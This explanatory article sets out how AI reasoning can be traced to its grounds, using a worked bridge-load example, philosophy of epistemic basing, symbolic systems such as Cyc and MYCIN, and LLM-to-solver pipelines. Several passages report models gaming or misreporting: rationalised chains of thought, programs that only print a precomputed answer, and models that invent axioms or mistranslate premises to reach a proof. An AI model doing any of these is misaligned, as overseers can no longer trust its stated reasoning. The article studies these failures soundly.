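# Traceable AI Reasoning and Its Relation to Interpretability

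## What it means to trace reasoning to its grounds

An AI system's reasoning is traceable if a person can follow each conclusion back, step by step, to the sources, observations, rules or assumptions on which it rests. Similarly, an auditor who doubts a figure in a set of audited accounts can trace it through the ledgers to particular receipts. Large language models, the most widely used AI systems today, do not have this property by default. They reach their answers through billions of arithmetic operations that no programmer wrote, and the reasons they give for an answer may not be the reasons they reached it.

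Researchers have tried several ways to make an AI system's reasoning traceable. Some make the system reason in explicit steps that a program can check. Others record what the system read and did, or keep the reasoning it writes out. Still others look inside the trained system for the computation itself, or try to train systems whose computation is easier to follow. These last two approaches belong to interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems work internally. Traceability and interpretability overlap, but one can exist without the other. Records may link an answer to a document even if no one understands the computation in between. A researcher may also understand much of that computation without learning which document a given answer came from.

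### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the program again, so an answer grows one token at a time. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that, whatever the user thinks the question is, the question really posed to the model is which words are likely to follow the ones it has received. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to give correct answers, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that current reasoning models still run on next-token prediction.

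The program is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Together these make up the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but none is labeled as the model's record of a date or a rule.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Users first prompted models to write one by putting a few worked problems before the question, with every intermediate step spelled out, which the model then imitated. Developers now train models to write such chains without the examples. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a written step can affect the answer, though it may not. According to *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website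 for AI safety research, a model that answers at once typically draws on human answers in its training text that resemble reliable sources, but when it writes out steps first, the steps are "more likely" to determine the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), however, cites evidence that reasoning models often leave out factors they used and sometimes settle on an answer before writing most of the reasoning.

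### Older meanings of traceability

The strictest use of the word "traceability" comes from measurement science. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines *metrological traceability* as the property of a measurement result that allows it to be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. For example, a technician checks a grocer's scale against a set of weights, which a laboratory has checked against better ones, and so on up to a national standard. NIST, the US standards institute, has adopted this definition and holds other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results, so a laboratory cannot rely on the body at the top of the chain to provide it.

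Some of the notes to the vocabulary's definition apply to reasoning almost unchanged. When a result depends on several inputs, each input needs its own chain, so the chains together may form a tree. The effort spent on each branch should match how much that input contributes to the result. A traceable result can still contain mistakes.

Software engineers use the word more loosely. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements, tests and tasks, especially where one item precedes another. An engineer with a failing test can then find the requirement it tests. A technical report on configuration management sets a stricter requirement, that each element of a product should establish "its reason for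 existing". Azarang separates three questions that the standards tend to combine. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability how things relate, and what he calls justifiability whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step that people took. Only the question of justifiability can be answered "no". A software release can be correctly linked to a test report even if the test examined last month's version.

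Work on accountability aims to trace a whole system and the people behind it. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability", and draws from them the demanding requirement to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll had already given a reason for looking beyond the single decision, warning that explanations of a tool's behaviour risk being "just-so" stories that lend credence to a wrong account. He wanted policy to make known the assumptions and choices behind a system, and the judgement that it was adequate for its use.

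Later writers on accountability also define traceability broadly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and connects it to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) credits Singh, Cobbe and Norval with a related approach called decision provenance. Its proponents track data as it moves between organisations because they hold that inspecting a model alone will not show who is answerable for what.

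A definition for AI reasoning can borrow several ideas from these uses, including an unbroken chain that ends at something named, a record that an outsider can inspect, and the question of whether the evidence justified the step. But these uses largely assume that the recorded chain produced the result. Nobody doubts this for a scale and its calibration history. The doubt is reasonable for a language model, because it generates plausible text and could write a convincing chain of reasoning for an answer it reached some other way.

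### Support: what makes a ground a good reason

Take an invented case. May a 40-tonne truck cross a certain bridge? An AI system has three documents to work from. An inspection report rates the bridge at 44 tonnes. A photo log shows corrosion on the girders. A maintenance manual contains a rule that girder corrosion cuts a bridge's rating by 15%. The limit is therefore

44 × (1 − 0.15) = 37.4 tonnes,

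and since 40 is more than 37.4, the answer is no. On the report alone it would have been yes.

Whether each document is a good reason for the answer is a question about support. It concerns the evidence and the conclusion, and it has the same answer whoever is reasoning. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the standard analysis of support in *The Uses of Argument*, where he imagines a challenger questioning someone who has made a claim. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the person must supply facts, which Toulmin called data and described as "the ground which we produce as support". If the challenger asks "How do you get there?", the person must supply a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from those facts to that claim. For example, the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject, and the warrant is that a man born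 in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin's later textbook replaced "data" with "grounds", as David Hitchcock records in *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002).

The bridge argument has two such steps. In the first, the rating and the corrosion lead to the limit of 37.4 tonnes, and the manual's 15% rule is the warrant. In the second, the limit and the truck's weight lead to the refusal. The warrant there is that a vehicle heavier than the limit may not cross, which none of the three documents states. Toulmin thought this was typical, since people cite their data and leave their warrants implicit. His full scheme also allows for a qualifier (the truck may *presumably* not cross), conditions of rebuttal (*unless* someone has repaired the girders since the photographs), and backing for the warrant, which here would be whatever engineering studies justify the 15% figure. Toulmin kept warrants separate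 from grounds, but for tracing AI reasoning it is more useful to count rules among the grounds, because a reader needs to know where the 15% came from as much as where the 44-tonne rating did.

Toulmin's scheme covers only how a claim is supported. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) observe in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on his model that Toulmin is not concerned with how someone arrived at an opinion. Hitchcock adds that many different rules, or warrants, would license the same step. Asking whether any of them holds evaluates the argument but does not reconstruct what the arguer had in mind.

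The same limit applies when researchers use Toulmin's scheme to measure reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) presents a metric that scores how well chains of thought are constructed in Toulmin's terms, without an answer key. Across 7 models and 39 benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.74), so well-constructed arguments tend to accompany right answers. But the metric uses only the text, so two runs that produce the same text get the same score even if the model's underlying computation differed.

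### Influence: what made the difference

Influence is a causal relation. An item influenced a conclusion if, had the item been different, the conclusion would or could have been different. Philosophers study the human version as the epistemic basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. Ye gives an example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in their coursework, and both believe they will get an A, Anna because of her marks and Barry because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but Barry's belief is flawed in a way that Anna's is not. Epistemologists say that both have propositional justification (good reasons are available to them) but only Anna has doxastic justification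 (she believes for those reasons), a distinction that Bondy and Carter discuss at length in *Well-Founded Belief*. A belief can also have a cause that gives the person no reason to think it true, as in *Epistemic Reasons II*, where a brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into a woman's head.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation. It describes correct actions with faulty explanations, and correct diagnoses that did not lead to working repairs. "Systematically" is a strong claim, but one can use the distinction without accepting it or supposing that a model has beliefs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction using only records and causes in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on AI agents (language models that call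 tools and act over many steps). They point out that a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

Suppose the system answers the bridge question twice and gives the same "no" and the same written argument, word for word. In one run, the model works from the three documents. In the other, the answer is determined by an old note in the system's memory, "closed to heavy trucks", which refers to a different bridge with a similar name, and the calculation in the written argument has no effect on the answer. The input also contains an invoice for repainting the railings, which is irrelevant to the question and doesn't affect the answer. Together, the two runs include every combination of influencing the answer and supporting it.

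| Item | Influenced the "no"? | Supports the "no"? | What a tester finds on changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion photos, in the run that worked from the documents | Yes | Yes | Photos of sound girders turn "no" into "yes" |
| The note about another bridge | Yes | No | Rewriting it as "open to all traffic" turns "no" into "yes" |
| Corrosion photos and the written argument, in the run that followed the note | No | Yes | Photos of sound girders leave the answer at "no" |
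| The invoice | No | No | Nothing changes |

A sound argument that the model did not use is troublesome because it can be useless for predicting what the model will do next. For this one truck, the answer is right and every line of the argument is valid, so a person who has checked each line needs nothing further. But suppose a 30-tonne truck arrives next. The documents allow it, since 30 is less than 37.4, so anyone who had believed the earlier argument would expect a "yes", but the system that follows the note will refuse again.

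A person can check whether a ground supports a claim by comparing their contents. Checking whether the ground influenced the answer requires an intervention, in which someone alters the ground, runs the system again and looks for a difference. Reading a reasoning trace can't replace this test because the trace, as Wang and colleagues stress, is "an artifact the model emitted" and not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

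Interventions can mislead, however. Suppose a tester raises the bridge's rating from 44 to 46 tonnes. The limit rises to 39.1 tonnes but the answer is still "no", so the tester might conclude that the rating played no part. The rating does affect the calculation, as the higher limit shows, but the answer changes only when the rating passes 40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47.1 tonnes.

A different problem arises when the model has a backup reason for its answer. If a road sign also bans vehicles over 35 tonnes, swapping in photos of spotless girders will not change the answer, even if the model relied on the real photos. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table that could stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the middle. The entry describes a remedy by the philosopher Kevin McCain, which is roughly to hold the reasons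 under study fixed, remove every other direct cause of the belief, and see whether the belief survives. For the bridge, that means blanking out the sign, keeping the documents and asking the question again.

The hardest case is one where an item supports a conclusion and influences it, but the influence doesn't depend on the support. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, becomes rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but is not part of his evidence for that belief. Similarly, in the bridge case, the photo log could be so long that it fills the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) and pushes out the inspection report. Without the report's rating, the system defaults to "no". The log shows a reason to refuse, but it caused the refusal through its length, so an equally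 long log of spotless girders would have had the same effect.

Philosophers disagree on how to rule such cases out. McCain counts only direct causes as the basis of a belief. Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it. McCain's version is easier to apply to machines because it amounts to testing each link separately. On his account, the refusal is based directly on the 37.4-tonne limit and the truck's weight, and depends only indirectly on the 44-tonne rating behind the limit. This is a good argument for tracing a conclusion back step by step and for distrusting a test that checks only the starting point and the conclusion.

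Some philosophers doubt that the causal part is needed. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated line of reasoning to the same conclusion. He sees that it is correct, but his feelings about the case are so strong that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, holding that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if he believes it only because of the cards.

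*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* takes a position on language models close to Lehrer's. It argues that people who complain that models "cannot explain themselves" have confused explaining an answer with reporting the activations that led to it. We want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, and human brains do not report their mechanism either.

Surely nobody at the bridge wants a list of activations, but the run that followed the note also passes this test, since its reasons are true and make sense of the answer. Bondy and Carter describe the distinction between being justified and being able to produce a justification as the current orthodoxy in epistemology. A person under pressure may discover good reasons that had played no part until then, and a model that has to explain an answer it has already given is in much the same position. In practice, a model's endorsement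 of its own argument is only more text, whereas an engineer can test what influenced the answer by changing the inputs.

### Five conditions for a full trace

A conclusion is traceable, then, if a person can follow it back, step by step, to grounds that both influenced it and support it. A trace is any record that someone offers as an account of how the system reached the conclusion. None of the standards above lists everything such a record would need, but together with Toulmin and the work on basing, they suggest five conditions.

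1. The trace omits nothing that mattered. If the note about the other bridge had any part in the refusal, the note is in the trace.
2. Its steps influenced the conclusion. Different girder photos would have changed the limit, and a sufficiently different limit would have changed the answer.
3. Each step has support. Taking 15% off 44 does give 37.4, and the manual's rule does apply to corrosion of the kind in the photographs.
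4. The chain ends in identified grounds. "An inspection report" is too vague; the trace gives the particular report, its date and the page with the rating. If a step rests on an assumption, or on something the model learned in training, the trace marks it as such.
5. Someone other than the system can check it. A reader can open the documents and redo the arithmetic, and a tester can change an input and run the system again.

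A trace can meet some of these criteria and fail others. In the run that followed the note, the written argument is well supported and identifies its grounds clearly, and an outsider can check its arithmetic in a minute, but it fails on omission and influence.

Omission is probably the hardest to rule out, because a reader can examine everything in a trace but has to look outside it to find what is missing. It is also unclear what should count as having "mattered". The model's command of English, for example, influenced the answer, but nobody wants that in the record. A sensible rule is to include anything that could have changed the conclusion, or a step towards it, if it had varied within the range the reader cares about. The metrologists' advice to match effort to contribution helps here, though it leaves room for judgement.

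The demand for identified grounds is also hard to meet because much of what a language model uses comes from training rather than from a document that a reader could open. A trace can honestly end in "learned in training," but the reader can't follow it further unless someone can find the training examples responsible.

Outside checking needs a lasting record that other people know how to use. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal unrelated to the metric with the same acronym, argues that existing methods for drawing out a model's reasoning never record it "in a form that survives the episode". According to the proposal, the field lacks a shared schema for recording the claim, the evidence and warrants offered for it, the tests applied and the verdict. Such a schema would make support much easier to inspect, but it would not establish influence by itself, since a system can fill in a form as fluently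 as it writes prose.

A conclusion can be false even when its trace is complete. Suppose the inspector meant to write 54 tonnes but typed 44. The real limit would be 45.9 tonnes and the truck could cross, yet the trace to the misprinted report might meet all five conditions. With the trace, though, anyone who doubts the answer can find the page with the rating and call the inspector.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with traceability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the answer. For the run that followed the old note, the explanation "an old note in memory decided it" would be perfectly faithful, but it would lead to no ground that supports the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* warns that a trace can help predict decisions and still be a rationalisation written to fit the outcome, so researchers have to test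 faithfulness rather than assume it. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. Someone watching the logs might notice the system relying on the wrong bridge's note without being able to reconstruct any argument about tonnages. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace, and the decorative calculation is as legible as the real one. Interpretability is the study of how a system works, and its mechanistic branch explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. An attribution graph, a map of which internal features affected which others on one prompt, might show that the note drove the answer, but the reader would still need the manual to check whether corroded girders justify taking 15% off the rating.

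## Reasoning in explicit steps that a program can check

One way to make a conclusion traceable is to build a system that can reach it only through recorded steps. The system stores facts and rules as separate statements, and a program called an inference engine combines them and lists the ones it used. In the bridge example, the 44-tonne rating, the corrosion and the 15% rule would be three entries on the list. The old note about a different bridge could affect the answer only if the engine applied a rule to it, in which case the list would include the note. So as long as the engine works as designed, the list shows what influenced the answer as well as what supports it.

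Some researchers think AI reasoning can be traceable only if it consists of explicit steps that a program can check, though they disagree about how much of an AI system's work can take that form.

### The case for explicit steps

Doug Lenat spent about four decades building Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that his team wrote by hand in formal logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. Under this requirement, a user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should reach ever more basic knowledge, "ultimately bottoming out in first principles and 'given' ground truths", and every fact and rule along the way should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard,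 but note that scientists do, as do families facing an important medical decision.

Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a person is smiling as they watch their daughter take her first step. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of rules then explains the conclusion. It is a strong argument but not a proof, because people do not *always* love their children. Cyc therefore gathers arguments on both sides and chooses between them using further rules, such as one that prefers specific rules to general ones. According to Lenat and Marcus, it produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" for each argument, with the source of everything in it.

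In 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a looser approach called Cognitive Emulation. Its main aim is to keep AI systems within a human range of abilities, which Conjecture hopes to do by understanding what it builds. If one of these systems played chess well, it would do so for the same reasons a good human player does. Engineers would build the systems from simpler parts. Each part could be a neural network or an ordinary program, as long as it did what a person's reasoning would do at that point and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Some Magic would remain, but engineers would keep track of where, so any gaps in a trace through the system would be labeled. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, in which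 programmers must mark code "unsafe" if it lacks the usual guarantees about memory.

Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is also motivated by safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. A core requirement is that humans understand "why it produces certain statements or decisions". One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over those theories. A user could ask for a "deep dive into why each argument is justified", much as scientists question each other's work in peer review.

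Bengio's team expects the theories to be readable because training would favour compact ones, in which a few causes explain each effect. But the inference machine is a neural network, and the team expects its quick answers to stay mostly uninterpretable. Even under this plan, then, the system could give an explicit explanation and expand it on request, but much of its computation would stay outside that explanation.

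*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) ties the explanation more closely to the answer. It describes a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The Predictor can do this in one pass, or it can average over a small sample of intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. A component called the Explainer supplies these statements, and the Predictor returns them as an "explanation trace". The statements are used in the calculation, but a neural network still supplies every probability in the average. A user who asks why one step is 90% likely therefore gets either a further explanation or only a number.

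The same design separates facts from claims in its training data. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the organisation that Bengio founded, explains that measurements, the outputs of computer code and mathematical proofs would enter the data as facts. Everything else would enter as a record of who claimed what, where and when, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the claim was true. The bridge's rating would become "an inspector wrote, on this date, that the rating is 44 tonnes", which leaves room for the possibility that the inspector meant 54. So far, Bengio and colleagues have given requirements for this sorting but no finished algorithm.

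### How programs keep track of their grounds

Engineers developed many of the techniques for explicit traces decades ago. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if–then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One rule was roughly that if an organism stains gram-positive, is spherical and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that goes up to 1) that it is a streptococcus. To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards from rules that concluded with an identity. It tried to establish their conditions from other rules and asked the doctor when no rule helped. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, and WHY again to see the rule that needed the first one's result. Typing HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion.

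These traces accurately recorded what the program had done, but they could leave out the reasons a doctor would need to agree with it. William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN for teaching, pointed to its rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN contained this rule (the warrant, in Toulmin's terms) but not the reason for it (the backing), which is that the drug discolours growing teeth.

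A trace also has to change when the beliefs it rests on change. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle had the program store a justification with every belief, made up of a list of beliefs that must hold and a list of beliefs that must not. For "the truck may cross", the first list would contain the bridge's 44-tonne rating and the truck's weight, and the second would contain "the girders have corroded". When somebody files the photo log showing corrosion, the program follows the stored links, withdraws "the truck may cross" and leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged.

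Doyle's program maintained one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that instead stores, with each belief, every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows. To check whether a conclusion still holds without a particular document, the program ignores the sets that contain the document and looks for any that remain. *Provenance Semirings* (2007), by Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen, expresses a related idea for databases in algebra. It assigns a letter to each input, then multiplies the letters of two inputs when a step needs both and adds them when either is enough.

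For the bridge, let R stand for the inspection report, P for the photo log, M for the manual's 15% rule, W for the truck's weight, and L for the rule that a vehicle over the limit may not cross. An inference engine cannot refuse the truck without L, so someone has to write that rule down. The refusal needs all five:

"no" = R × P × M × W × L

Withdrawing a document means setting its letter to zero. Withdrawing the photo log makes the whole product zero, so the refusal loses its only derivation. The system then falls back on the 44-tonne rating and lets the truck cross.

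Now suppose that a maintenance crew files a separate note, C, which also reports corroded girders. Either the log or the note is enough to bring in the 15% rule, so their letters add:

"no" = R × (P + C) × M × W × L = RPMWL + RCMWL

Setting P to zero removes the first term but leaves the second, and the answer is still "no". Withdrawing the manual would remove both terms. De Kleer's method gives the same result in the form of two sets of assumptions, {R, P, M, W, L} and {R, C, M, W, L}.

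Backup reasons can mislead a tester who only swaps the photos, but the formula handles them well because it shows the photos in one of two sufficient derivations. However, somebody has to describe the inputs correctly. If the crew never visited the bridge and wrote its note from the photo log, then C is really P × J, where J is the crew's judgement. The expression in brackets becomes P + PJ, which is zero without P, so the refusal no longer follows when the photos are removed.

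The letters can also stand for numbers, such as the degree of trust in each source. Taking the minimum wherever the formula multiplies and the maximum wherever it adds then gives the degree of trust in the conclusion. With trust of 0.9 in the log, 0.6 in the note and 1 in everything else, the refusal scores 0.9, and withdrawing the log lowers it to 0.6. But the basic algebra covers only conclusions that follow from what is present. A "yes" for the truck depends partly on the *absence* of any report of corrosion, and representing that requires something like Doyle's second list.

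### Language models that write for a checker

All of these programs need their facts and rules in a formal language. People used to write these by hand, but language models can now do the translation. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a 2023 method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into Python or into a logic or planning language, and another program solves it. *Logic-LM* (2023) does the same with logic solvers and states that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is ...". For the bridge, the model would write one line that multiplies 44 by 0.85 and another that compares the result with 40, and running those lines would give the answer.

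Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they write the program, and the answer may come from that chain of thought instead of from the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 100 problems from each of four collections, which involved scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. The models were prompted to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the 2,000 runs, they worked on the solution in the chain of thought anyway, and in 77% the chain of thought contained a complete answer.

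Most of the programs then computed the answer afresh, so the earlier effort was merely wasted. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the chain of thought, including 47 that only printed it. In the bridge example, such a program would contain only an instruction to print "no". When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search found the right one. When it was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed a test of their output. Checking the output therefore doesn't distinguish a program that computes the answer from one that copies it. One model on one kind of task produced 40 of the 47 cases, but a user with a single program would have to read it to know whether it was one of them.

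Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues removed 97% of it, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This is a promising way to design a system so that the program influences the answer. A model that has never seen the number 44 can't have worked out 37.4 in advance, so the program has to calculate it.

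*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of thought that a model has already written. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the formula follows from or contradicts what the earlier steps established. If it does neither, the language model looks for a premise in the question, a source document or common sense that would make the step follow, and the solver checks that the premise is consistent and sufficient. VeriCoT flags the step as ungrounded if no premise works.

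In VeriCoT's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows from his year of birth only once VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their year of birth. The next step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers anyone under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without any further premise.

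Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small logic problems) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Chains that pass VeriCoT's check are more likely to reach a correct answer, by 18 points on logic problems but only about 3 in biomedicine. Most chains failed, usually because VeriCoT found no premise to support a step. When the model was given its errors and revised its reasoning, the pass rate rose by about 12 points on average. Newer models would probably do better, but one limit doesn't depend on the model's ability. VeriCoT starts from a step and searches for premises that would justify it, so it may find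 a good reason that the model never used.

The *TRACE* record schema, proposed in July 2026, extends checking from answers to actions. It records the justification for each commitment an agent makes, rather than logging everything the agent does. Its main rule is "no durable state change without a record", so an agent may not save a memory or go ahead with a plan until a record with a verdict exists.

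The proposal illustrates this with a flood rescue. A prediction model gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success through a northern channel, but its other scores show that the situation is unlike those it can reliably predict. The record defers the claim and names the missing observation. A drone then finds debris in the channel, a new record rejects the route without erasing the old one, and another record approves a detour. The numbers are invented, and no one has yet reported how agents perform with the schema. The proposal does name results that would count against it, such as an agent with records doing no better than an identical agent without them. It also acknowledges that the checks verify "field consistency, not field truth", so a model can pass them with fabricated evidence.

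### Proofs that anyone can check

The clearest case of an AI's conclusion with every step checked is in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can verify each inference. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day.

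A Lean proof is a trace in the strict sense, at least of what supports its conclusion. A reader can follow any line back through earlier results to the axioms, and a single command lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. Most theorems depend on at most three, all standard. If the writer skipped a step using Lean's placeholder for unfinished work, the list includes that placeholder too. A reader can check all of this without trusting the model that wrote the proof.

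The file doesn't show how the model found the proof. It contains no abandoned attempts, and it doesn't list the papers or training examples that suggested the method. People can therefore accept a theorem and still dispute where its ideas came from, as Live Science reported in September 2026 about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This missing history doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. It matters more to anyone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem, just as the sound argument about the 40-tonne truck didn't show what the system would do with a 30-tonne one.

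Lean also reduces the work of translation but doesn't eliminate it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top, with its definitions, correctly expresses the local smoothing conjecture, though they don't have to read the thousands of lines of proof.

### When translation changes the meaning

Outside mathematics, few people state their questions so exactly, and a solver will reason correctly from a bad translation. Lenat and Marcus report that the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date into a logical formula. The result looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date, rather than "you", as doing the touching.

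Smaller mistakes are harder to see, and Feng and colleagues' own example contains one. They write that VeriCoT would report the false step "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But the rule they formalised sets only an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age. It omits the lower limit, which is that somebody born in 2005 was at least 17 in 2023. Without that limit, Charlie could be 12, so the solver would report the step as unsupported rather than contradictory.

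*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes programs that fail to run from programs that run but encode the wrong meaning. The first kind of failure is obvious, but the second produces a trace that reaches the wrong conclusion without raising an error. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well models translate steps of mathematical reasoning, includes this "semantic drift" among its types of failure. It also requires a faithful translation to preserve mistakes, because a translator that repairs an invalid step hides the error from the checker.

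Models sometimes distort the translation to get the proof they need. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether it helps to have a model translate the premises first and prove the conclusion in a separate stage. This changed the form of the problem but did not remove it. GPT-5 made up axioms during the proof, which comparing the two stages could reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises in the first stage, and a second language model acting as judge did not detect it.

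Missing assumptions also cause trouble. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck in legal reasoning with solvers. The solver often left a conclusion undecided when language models had labelled it as following, because the argument needed an assumption that nobody had written down, like rule L in the bridge case. The language models were more accurate partly because they relied on assumptions that weren't in the text, and a reader needs to see those assumptions to trace the conclusion.

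One reply from defenders of explicit steps is to translate more than once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a system called LINC that reduces translation errors by generating several translations and taking a majority vote. This should work for random slips, but it won't help if the model makes the same mistake each time. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to reference formulas that a fixed procedure derives from the sentence's structure. The procedure can allow for several readings of a sentence. That matters for two sentences that Lenat and Marcus discuss, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother", which have the same grammar although all Swedes have the same king and most have different mothers. Choosing the right reading takes knowledge of monarchies and families, which a check on structure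 doesn't provide.

An explicit translation lets a reader look for errors by comparing each formula with the sentence it came from. Cyc makes this easier by turning its formulas back into stilted but readable English. When a neural network misreads a sentence internally, there is no formula to compare. An explicit translation can still be wrong, but it gives the reader a short and definite list of things to check.

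### Knowledge that resists explicit rules

Cyc also shows how much work explicit knowledge takes. By 2023 it held tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which had taken about 2,000 person-years to produce. Its staff found gaps by studying ordinary sentences. If a horse enters a barn "while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not. Somebody had to write down both facts, generalise them and allow for exceptions. Lenat and Marcus doubt whether even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

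Reasoning is also slow if the logic is rich enough to express what people say. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. Its general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort, but the team switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks "beyond logic alone".

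Lenat and Marcus suggest that a language model could propose rules in bulk, and Cyc could test each one against what it can already prove or disprove. They also describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic that found very noisy statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc treated each link as a hypothesis and searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, so researchers could test the explanation by looking for them in the patient data.

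The other proposals also make room for inexplicit knowledge. Conjecture would allow some Magic and label it. Bengio and colleagues would let a theory include a specialised machine-learning predictor as a last resort. In the bridge case, an inspector or image model has to judge from the photographs that the brown patches are corrosion. A trace could record that judgement as a ground, along with who or what made it, and proceed by explicit steps from there. This works well for load limits or tax law, where most of the argument consists of written rules, but less well for a diagnosis from an X-ray, where nearly all the difficulty lies in a judgement that the trace can't break into explicit steps.

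### What Cognitive Emulation leaves open

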